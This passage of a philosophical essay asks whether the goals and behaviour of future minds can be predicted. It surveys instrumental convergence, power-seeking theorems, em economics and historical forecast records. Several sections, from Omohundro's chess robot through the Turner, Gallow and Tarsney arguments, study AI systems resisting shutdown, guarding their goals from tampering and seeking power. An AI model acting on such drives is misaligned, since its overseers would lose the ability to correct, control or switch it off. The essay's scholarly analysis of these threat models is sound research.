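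It is hard to know how far these trends extend. Regardless of how more capable systems behave, the single case of emergent misalignment shows that experts in 2025 could badly misjudge what training would do. The results about coherence are trends across existing models, and they point in different directions depending on whether one measures choices, effort or errors. None of these models had spent a century revising its own goals or designed its own replacement. If the successors do such things, their final goals will depend partly on a process that nobody has yet observed.

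### Successors who used to be human

Even if the successors are people who have altered themselves, we may not be able to predict their goals from what we know about human wants, though we know a lot. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave a reason for doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks the reader to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all accepted, and they say that it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that the reader can't decide rationally by imagining life as a vampire and judging how much she would like it, because she doesn't know what it is like and becoming a vampire would change what she likes.

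The friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter either. They judge their new lives by preferences the change gave them, and might well have hated those lives if they had kept their old preferences. Paul makes the same argument about having a first child. She suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy the new life.

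Paul's argument is about choosing for oneself, and predicting someone else is often easier. A man without children can't know what it would be like to love his own child, but he can predict that his pregnant sister will love hers, because he has seen many other parents. Paul objects to relying on such evidence when making one's own choice, because it hands over one of the most personal decisions of one's life to statistics about strangers. A forecaster isn't making the choice, so this objection doesn't apply. But the first people to enhance their minds far beyond the human range will have no predecessors, so the forecaster will have no statistics to use.

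Bostrom's point about higher-order desires and Paul's argument apply to different kinds of change. If the smoker takes a drug that only removes her craving, we can predict what she will want afterwards from her wish to be rid of it. A person who triples her memory isn't choosing new desires but may get some anyway. She might even lose the higher-order desires that led her to do it. So before the transition, we should be more confident in predicting the desires that people deliberately give themselves than those that come as side effects.

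Caring about one's ancestors could be of the first kind. The first altered humans will have unaltered parents, and some will probably want to make sure they keep loving them. If the technology lets them protect that feeling, a forecaster can predict that it will survive in them. Their children, who never knew the grandparents as equals, may see no reason to keep it.

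## Do shared constraints make behaviour predictable when goals are unknown?

Even if a forecaster can't confidently infer the successors' final goals from their origins, they can still look for choices that would serve nearly any goal, or that rivals would force on an agent regardless of its goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot that wants only to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to get more computing power and protect its goal from tampering, because it would play less chess if it stopped caring about the game. These reasons hardly depend on chess, and a robot that wanted to count grains of sand would have them too.

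Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A convergent instrumental goal is one that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The successors might want nearly anything, according to the orthogonality thesis, but if Bostrom is right, someone who knows nothing else about them can still expect them to gather energy and avoid destruction.

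### Nine agents in ten

The formal argument rests mostly on counting outcomes. Imagine an agent that can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine other outcomes within its reach. We don't know how it ranks the ten, so we treat each as equally likely to be its favourite. Nine in ten such agents will therefore stay on to reach their favourite outcome, and they don't need to value their own existence to do so.

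*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general result about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. It defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have and not counting the reward for the state it starts in. If each outcome in the example is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent that is off averages 1/2, while one that is on can pick the best of nine outcomes and averages 9/10.

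The theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. If an agent gives each of the ten outcomes a different value, those values can be rearranged among the outcomes in 3,628,800 ways. In 3,265,920 of them, or nine in ten, the highest value lands on an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean that this kind of majority exists whatever the starting values are. The theorem applies when the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of the options available after the other.

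The agent doesn't have to choose perfectly either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting. If the agent in the example picks at random from its three favourite outcomes, the chance that it stays on is still 9/10.

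### From useful to likely

Bostrom's thesis infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and he might fail. To find out how much of the thesis still holds, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and grants that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

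Gallow confirms the counting argument. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from many others, she will probably wait. But this depends on her being able to choose later. If staying on would lead to one of the nine outcomes at random, she would be exactly as likely to prefer switching off as staying on.

Keeping more choices open can also mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end the game and live, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most nine rounds, she has ten plans, from stopping at once to pulling the trigger nine times, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she will probably play.

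Gallow finds only three biases in Sia's choices. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. The biases he does find can be small. In his example with three acts, Sia is most likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance, but she does so only about 38 per cent of the time. She chooses the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent of the time.

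Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. A natural reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides to abandon it, and can foresee that the goal will then be less likely to be achieved. This seems right for deliberate changes, but it doesn't cover goals that drift without the agent noticing.

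### How to count goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we learn little about an agent's behaviour by shuffling its values among possible outcomes. He considers his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. If we shuffle his values among those four outcomes, a crime ranks highest in three-quarters of the shuffles. But he is not 75 per cent likely to commit one, because he did not get his values from a random shuffle during his upbringing. He argues that AI systems need not get theirs that way either, even if their training is far from perfect.

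The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the example with ten outcomes, we could replace "off" with 81 ways of counting sheep. Dreamland would then contain 81 of the 90 outcomes, and nine agents in ten would end up there. If defenders of the theorem accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they answer that a sensible agent would regard all 81 as much the same, they admit that we can't predict anything from the count until we know which differences the agent cares about.

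A defender could say that the outside world offers far more variety than any dream, so a fair count would favour staying on. That is plausible for agents whose goals concern the outside world. To apply it to the successors, we would need to know that their final goals are of this kind. That isn't much to know, and people who build machines usually want them to do things in the world. So the argument from counting probably needs some information about goals, but perhaps only a little.

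In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers the whole range that another does and extends it in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility is virtually certain to choose the larger range, whatever the agent's goals. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, because a living agent can often produce the same outcome as its death would by doing nothing.

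But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. In another example with ten outcomes, an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

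| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants a better chance of getting it. A forecaster who knows only that the successors seek power can't predict which option they will take.

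Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when agents could gain more power. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The thesis may predict rather little in a world with many comparable powers, where no agent can hope for so much and trying is risky. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them. But when there are many rivals, competition may make behaviour predictable.

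### Selection without foresight

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict which road the travellers still moving will be on, without knowing what any of them wants. Alchian used the story to explain why surviving firms can look like profit-maximisers even if their owners never tried to maximise profit.

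Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He accepted that the preferences of advanced civilisations are very uncertain, but argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, including how long they stay at each stop and how many ships they send onward.

Two groups of colonists might fly at a tenth of the speed of light between stops ten light-years apart, with one group staying 1,000 years at each stop and the other 100. After 100,000 years, the patient group would have travelled about 900 light-years and the hurried group 5,000. Everyone at the frontier would belong to the hurried group, even if nearly all the original colonists were patient. Frontier colonists may also use up local resources to launch more ships, because whoever stays behind is left with the shortage.

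The forecast covers what these colonists do but leaves their motives mostly open. They might hurry out of piety, greed or fear of their neighbours. The forecast also applies only to the frontier. Colonists who settle far behind it can live more slowly, as long as nobody comes back to take what they have.

Selection also needs time and reliable inheritance. If the children of hurried colonists often prefer to stay put, their group loses its lead. People in rich countries today have far fewer children than they could support, which suggests that selection can be slow. Hanson argues in his 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time" that we live in a brief exception between long ages when most people live near subsistence. He may be right, but the theory doesn't predict when the exception will end.

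In 1998 Bostrom made a related, less detailed forecast. He expected a superintelligence to start a spherical wave of colonisation that would spread at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, such a wave would cross 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, in 200,000 years.

The forecast that the successors will spread to other stars is one of the better-supported ones, for two separate reasons. Matter and energy help with many goals, and if there are many agents, those that stay at home don't prevent others from leaving. The forecast could still be wrong if there is a single superintelligence with a modest aim. Gallow imagines one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so a trip to another star would waste its time.

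### What a copied worker earns

Bostrom had suggested using economics to predict how competing agents would behave, though he suspected that there might be only one agent. Hanson tried this in great detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other machines with human abilities, that copying them is cheap, and that they sell their work in competitive markets.

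The main result is that wages fall almost to the cost of running an em. Suppose an em lawyer's work sells for $50 an hour, and the hardware, energy and space needed to run her cost $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy of her gains $49 an hour, so people make more copies. The extra lawyers push the price down, but at $10 a new copy still brings in $9 more than it costs, so copying continues until the wage is close to $1. If demand doubles each time the price halves, this takes fifty times as many lawyers. Training that many humans would take decades, but ems can be ready as soon as someone has copied the files and built the hardware.

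Even if most lawyers refused to be copied for a life on such pay, the wage would hardly change. If one good lawyer in a thousand agrees, her copies can fill every post, and the other 999 can't charge much more than she does. A lawyer with a unique skill could limit her copies and keep her price high, but only until somebody else with the same skill undercut her.

The argument therefore predicts motives as well as prices. Nearly all working ems would be copied from people who accepted these terms, and would share the traits that led them to accept, such as a love of work or a relaxed attitude to being one copy among thousands. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people. Their lives needn't be miserable, since a computer can provide a pleasant virtual office cheaply.

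Hanson bases this forecast of motives on inheritance as well as competition, because ems start out with human desires. For software that was never human, we can use the same reasoning to predict that the price of its work will fall towards the cost of running it, but not to predict what it will want. Hanson also thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar before something else replaces it. Even if he is right about ems, we would learn little from them about a civilisation a thousand years past the transition.

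### Who could suspend the competition?

Both of Hanson's forecasts fail if somebody is strong enough to forbid the winning behaviour. A world government could restrict the copying of em lawyers and keep their wage at $30, if nobody beyond its reach could sell the same work for less. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. It could be a machine, a government or a coalition whose members reliably keep their agreements. He argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked competition might eliminate the kinds of minds and activities we value, and that preventing this could require a singleton.

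A singleton is also harder to predict because, without rivals, its behaviour depends much more on what it wants. Tarsney's argument implies that we might foresee agents trying to reach such a position. But once an agent is secure there, it needs only enough power to stay, and we can infer little from instrumental convergence about how it will use the rest of its power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) whether good values can survive long competition with rivals that care only about winning. They might not, because small differences in growth compound. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a little on things it loves, such as an archive of its ancestors' lives, and grows by 4 per cent. After a thousand years, the second group holds about 0.007 per cent of their combined wealth.

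A group that wants to fund an archive could keep its share of resources by copying a rival that reinvests everything, then pay for the archive later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this idea the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. Competition determines how both groups behave in the meantime but doesn't change their final goals. The plan fails if the group's values forbid the winning methods, for instance because those methods are cruel, or if the archive can't wait because the records are decaying. So competition threatens values about how to act more than values about how things eventually turn out.

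Human preferences might also lose influence even if no machine seeks power and nobody intends the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill these roles better, organisations that still rely on people fall behind, and people slowly lose the influence they had from being needed.

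The argument is about incentives, not something that has already happened. Voters might also change the rules while they still have influence. But the argument raises another problem for predicting the successors' world from their makers' values, because that world could differ from what those values suggest even if each machine did exactly what its owner asked.

### Limits on everyone

The two groups could not keep growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year for a thousand years, at least in their use of energy. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If that rose by 5 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in a little over 600 years. Further growth would require other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can reach them. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so doubling the time gives at most eight times the volume, whereas 5 per cent annual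 growth multiplies energy use by eight about every 43 years.

Unless present physics is badly wrong, the successors' growth will therefore have to slow, whatever they value. They might get more out of each unit of energy for a while, but reinvestment would eventually bring smaller returns. A group that spent part of its income on an archive would then lose ground more slowly to groups that reinvested everything.

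The speed of light also makes a large territory hard to govern. A government that sends a question to a colony 100 light-years away must wait at least 200 years for the answer. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would seem like 200 million years. A singleton spanning such distances would probably have to settle the colonists' goals, or at least their rules, before they left.

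These limits do not determine the successors' final goals. A civilisation with the whole energy output of a star could use it to relive the fourteenth century in every detail or to make park benches.

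## How well have people foreseen motives and choices across earlier transformations?

Premise 4 of the argument for unpredictability is that evidence about motives from before the transition does not apply to the minds that come after it. Nobody can test this directly, but people forecast what would follow earlier upheavals, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Industrialisation is the most useful case, because it changed how most people live and economists wrote about its future near the start and well after it was under way.

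### Keynes's two forecasts

The best-known of these forecasts is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, at the start of the Great Depression, that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He also expected people to share the little remaining work by working three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us", meaning our ingrained need to be busy.

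With four years left in Keynes's forecast, output per person is between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain and roughly six times in the United States, about as he predicted. But British workers still average about 32 hours a week, about twice what he predicted, and full-time workers average more than 36.

Keynes could forecast wealth without knowing much about what people would want. A fourfold rise over a century takes growth of 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise takes 2.1 per cent. He believed that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 per cent a year, and he supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent. His larger conclusion, that the struggle for subsistence could be nearly over by 2030, assumed no important wars or increase in population. Both assumptions soon proved wrong, but living standards still rose about as much as he predicted.

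Keynes's forecast about wealth came out right partly because people took less leisure than he expected. If British workers cut their week from 32 hours to 15 and produced the same amount per hour, output per person would be only a little over twice its 1930 level.

Keynes's forecast about working hours depended on assumptions about motives. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which we satisfy only by rising above our neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to turn to other things once they had met their absolute needs. Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, point to his assumption that people would lose the desire to consume for its own sake. A worker whose hourly pay had risen fivefold could earn her 1930 income in about nine hours a week, but few people have settled for that income.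 Higher pay also makes leisure more expensive, since she gives up five times as much pay for each hour off. Growth also changed what people wanted, as becoming a vampire does in Paul's example. People now save for holidays by jet, which nobody did in 1930.

Another explanation, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. If so, Keynes may have been more wrong about who would get the money than about what ordinary workers would do with it.

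He also had some evidence from people who were already free from need. He called the wealthy of his day "our advance guard" and thought most of them had failed disastrously at living well without work, but he felt sure that everyone else would do better with a little more experience. Forecasters should probably give more weight than he did to evidence from people already living under the conditions they are predicting.

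Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, judges Keynes's prediction more favourably because he counts free time over a whole life. According to AIER, an American economics institute, his method assumes eight hours of sleep a night, which leaves 112 waking hours a week. British workers around 1930 had 65.5 of those hours free, and a fifteen-hour week would have given them 97, an increase of 48 per cent. Crafts finds that expected lifetime hours of leisure and home production in the UK rose by more than that, by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011, mostly because people live longer and spend many more years in retirement.

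This supports the forecast of total free time better than the forecast of what people would choose. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives Crafts's estimates for men aged 20. Between 1951 and 2011, their expected hours outside work rose by about 85,000, while their expected hours of work fell by about 24,000. So nearly three-quarters of the extra free time came from living longer.

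### Smith, Malthus and Ricardo

Keynes could extrapolate from more than a century of growth. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who published their main works between 1776 and 1817 in the first country to industrialise, all expected growth to stop.

The historian E. A. Wrigley argues in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) and later books that the classical economists reasoned well about the economy they knew. He calls it an organic economy because nearly everything that people ate, wore or burned came from plants or from animals that ate plants. Land therefore limited output. As the population grew, farmers had to cultivate worse land or work the good land harder, and each extra worker added less than the one before. Eventually wages would fall close to subsistence and profits would be too low for anyone to bother investing.

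Coal removed this limit, because it holds energy that plants stored over millions of years. Wrigley estimated that to replace their coal with firewood, England and Wales would have needed woodland covering around a third of their land in 1800 and about one and a half times their whole area by 1850.

The three economists knew about coal, and Smith discussed its price, but they didn't foresee how much of the economy it could run once engines turned heat into motion. They mistook a limit on existing methods for a limit on growth. We could make the same mistake about the successors. The speed of light limits any method, as far as anyone knows, but a detailed simulation of the fourteenth century may require too much computing power only for the computers we can imagine.

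People have a mixed record of foreseeing motives. Smith thought that the desire to better our condition stays with us all our lives, which describes modern workers better than Keynes did. Malthus thought that higher wages would generally lead to larger families, though he allowed that people might marry later. But from the late nineteenth century, couples in richer European countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier.

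Smith got the constraint wrong and the motive roughly right, so we cannot generalize from Keynes that constraints are easier to foresee than choices.

### Do values follow energy?

If a society's conditions determined its values, a forecaster could predict motives by predicting conditions. The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris defends such a theory in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy limits how it can organise itself, and that societies whose values suit their organisation outcompete the others.

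Morris finds that foragers, who own little and move often, tend to share what they have, resent anyone who tries to rule them, and tolerate a lot of violence. Farming societies accept large inequalities of rank and wealth and between men and women, but tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels mostly favour political equality and equality between men and women, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate the least violence of the three.

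Keynes had reasoned similarly about money. He thought people admired avarice because it helped to accumulate capital, and that once accumulation no longer mattered they would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". People don't see it that way yet, but his prediction is untested, because accumulation still matters and he said the change would have to wait at least another hundred years.

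Morris printed replies from his critics in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that farming societies varied too much for the theory, and pointed to ancient Athens, whose male citizens governed themselves as equals. His objection matters for prediction, because a theory with many exceptions gives weaker forecasts. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people happen to hold from those really worth holding. That distinction matters little here, because prediction is only about the values people will hold. She also doubted that people could go on holding a value if they thought of it only as a tool for keeping their society going.

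Even without exceptions, Morris's theory would have been hard to use for prediction. He fitted it to three kinds of society whose values he already knew. Someone in 1700 who believed that values follow energy would have had to foresee the importance of coal and work out which values suited an economy that ran on it. The theory also assumes that people everywhere share some evolved concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, which each society interprets differently. Machines might not share these concerns, even if altered humans kept them.

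### Scoring the science-fiction writers

Keynes and Malthus are famous, so they may be unrepresentative. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a fairer sample when deciding how much to trust long-range forecasts about AI. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for predicting accurately.

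Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and its contractors marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, first for all of them and then for those about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting the second group leaves predictions about how technology would interact with the economy and culture, which depends more on what people choose.

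| Writer | Correct on what technology can do | Correct on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

*Ambiguous predictions and near misses are left out.*

All three writers did worse in the second column. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a reason to expect this. If research continues, people will probably obtain most of the important capabilities that are physically possible, so we can foresee some of them by studying what physics allows. But having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

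The gap is suggestive, but these percentages are hard to interpret. An author can score well by predicting the obvious, and the predictions in the two columns may not have been equally hard. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, judges a different group, the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia, much more harshly. He scores the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86 per cent. Karnofsky cites another assessment, which found that about as many of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were true as false.

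One of Luu's cases is Jacque Fresco, who claimed in *Looking Forward* (1969) that one could predict the future by first knowing what people would value and then deriving the rest. This resembles Bostrom's track hypothesis, except that Fresco never explained how to find out what people would value. According to Luu, Fresco assumed that they would share his values, and none of his predictions that have come due was accurate.

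### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

Forecasts can be tested more exactly when they are stated as probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts they had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change or regions would secede. These were partly forecasts of choices, since a government that can build a bomb may decide not to.

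The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

| 25-year forecasts | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the true average frequency | Always predicting no change |
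|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The third column is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. On average, the nuclear experts gave a 72 per cent chance to the cases in which a country later declared itself a nuclear power, and 9 per cent to the rest. Experts had no advantage in forecasting border changes, perhaps because borders change for many different local reasons.

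*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by the same researchers to commentators, discusses why the non-experts did worse on nuclear weapons. The political scientist Etel Solingen had suggested that they reasoned mainly from rivalry, assuming that states in a dangerous world cannot fully trust their protectors, so those that can build a bomb eventually will. This argument predicts behaviour from competition alone, and it overestimates how many states will build bombs. The non-experts gave Japan and South Korea a 10 per cent chance each, against the experts' 5 per cent, and gave Saudi Arabia 14 per cent against 6. The differences are small, and the pattern did not hold for Germany and Iran, but they fit Solingen's view that a forecaster also has to know about each country's domestic politics and what sanctions would cost it.

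People can sometimes foresee choices a quarter of a century ahead. Tetlock and colleagues say they made this possible by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They picked things that change slowly, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. Knowledge that helps a forecaster in quiet times can make them worse at foreseeing a break. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The nuclear experts had thought war less likely than the non-experts did, so they would have scored worse on that question, with 0.85 against 0.73.

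Neither the audit nor the 25-year study includes the kind of change Vinge had in mind. The world of 2022 had smartphones and new nuclear powers, but the people making the decisions had the same kind of brain as the forecasters and wanted many of the same things. The same is true of industrialisation. These records are evidence about whether knowledge of motives still holds when circumstances change, but they provide almost no evidence about Premise 4, which concerns a change in the minds themselves.

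### Predicting the wheel

Some philosophers think that forecasts across such changes fail for logical reasons, so better methods could not help. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict the future course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods. He reasoned that anyone who can foresee a discovery has already made it, which is also the reasoning behind Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy.

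Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because he has just invented it.

The story rules out predicting an invention in enough detail to make it, but vaguer forecasts are still possible. The man could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and he would have been right without inventing anything. Asimov likewise didn't need to know how to build a telephone screen to predict, in 1964, that people would use one to study documents and read passages from books.

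MacIntyre's example also applies less well to motives than to machines, because describing a wheel completely amounts to inventing it, while a person can describe a value completely without adopting it. Keynes clearly described a society that despises the love of money, but he lacked evidence that people would come to live that way. The argument does apply to wants that depend on a discovery. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that people would want faster broadband, though anyone could have predicted that they would want to hear from distant relatives sooner.

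Popper did not think he had ruled out all social prediction. His argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge can influence them, and he said economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. The argument also does not rule out forecasts based on physical limits, unless new knowledge overturns the physics.

In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes made a conditional forecast about a motive. He warned that if the victors of the First World War deliberately impoverished Central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp." Many readers have since found this prescient. Tetlock and colleagues point out that even the shrewdest observer in 1919 could not have foreseen the particular events that followed, such as the rise of the Nazi Party. Keynes could still foresee the desire for revenge because there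 were many historical examples of how people behave after a humiliating defeat. A forecaster can make a similar conditional forecast about the successors, but has no earlier examples of how such minds behave under any conditions.

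## Do forecasts fail at one boundary or fade gradually?

The phrase "left of the boom" implies a single moment at which forecasts of motives stop working, and so does Vinge's "opaque wall". In the 1998 exchange, Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future foggier, but he saw no sharp edge and thought our vision "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

The difference matters to anyone forecasting whether the successors will care about their ancestors. If forecasts fail at one boundary, a forecast for the last day before the transition may be quite good, while one for the next day is worthless. If they fade gradually, a forecaster might be fairly confident about the first altered humans, less confident about their grandchildren, and close to guessing about a civilisation a thousand years later.

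### Whose horizon?

Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the exchange, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer. A sailor with eyes two metres above the sea can see about five kilometres, and a lookout thirty metres up can see about twenty. The horizon also recedes as the ship moves. Chislenko wrote that people could reach the Concept Horizon at many different points, and that most people had already reached theirs, since they could no longer follow how technology and society were developing.

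If he is right, the point at which forecasts fail depends on who makes them. People in 2040 will see further ahead than we do, much as Moravec expected of anyone who advances along with the technology.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to defining the singularity as a point past which we cannot predict. By that definition, he wrote on his blog, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader replied that people know a lot about both: shares tend to rise over the long run, with occasional violent swings, and climate scientists disagree by only a few degrees of warming. The reply is fair, but it also counts against a single boundary, because people can know the general pattern without knowing tomorrow's price.

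Szabo also pointed out that few people in the 1440s imagined a society where most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable", meaning that nobody could have said beforehand where their forecasts would go wrong. Vinge, by contrast, claimed to know roughly when forecasts would fail. Another reader suggested that the future becomes baffling sooner than it used to, since a person moved from 1600 to 1650 would be less surprised than one moved from 1960 to 2010. If that trend continued, people would be able to forecast less and less far ahead.

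### Two growth curves

The mathematical meaning of "singularity" suggests a more exact boundary. Let x be a measure of capability, such as computing power, that starts at 1. If x grows at a rate equal to its own size, then dx/dt = x and x = e^t, which is exponential growth. Capability doubles about every 0.69 units of time, and the curve looks the same from every point on it, steep ahead and flat behind, so no date is special.

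If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square (dx/dt = x²), then x = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

| Time t | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no finite value |

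Hanson described the reasoning behind the second curve. An engineer redesigns herself to be 1 per cent smarter, then does it again. If every step takes the same amount of thinking, she completes steps at a rate proportional to her intelligence, x. Each step also adds an amount proportional to x, so her intelligence grows at a rate proportional to x². Hanson doubted that the steps would stay equally hard, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. If the work per step grows in proportion to her intelligence, growth is only exponential, and if the work grows faster, growth is slower still. He noted that average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating.

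Nothing physical is likely to reach infinity. Another commentator in 1998 remarked that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. If we subtract x³/1000 from the growth rate in the second equation, x levels off at 1000. When x is 10, the growth rates with and without this term differ by only 1 per cent, so someone living then could hardly tell which equation was true.

This happened to a forecast from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve very like 1/(1 − t) to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, but the actual population was about 7.5 billion. Growth had slowed since the late 1960s, mainly because couples had fewer children. The formula failed because people's choices changed growth, and it had no term for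 how many children they wanted.

A curve can also become infinite because of the scale used to measure it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines scoring chess programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. A program whose score at time t is t improves steadily and reaches perfection at time 1. If we instead measure its ability as 1/(1 − score), that ability becomes infinite at time 1. The program plays the same games on either scale, and Hutter finds the first scale more plausible.

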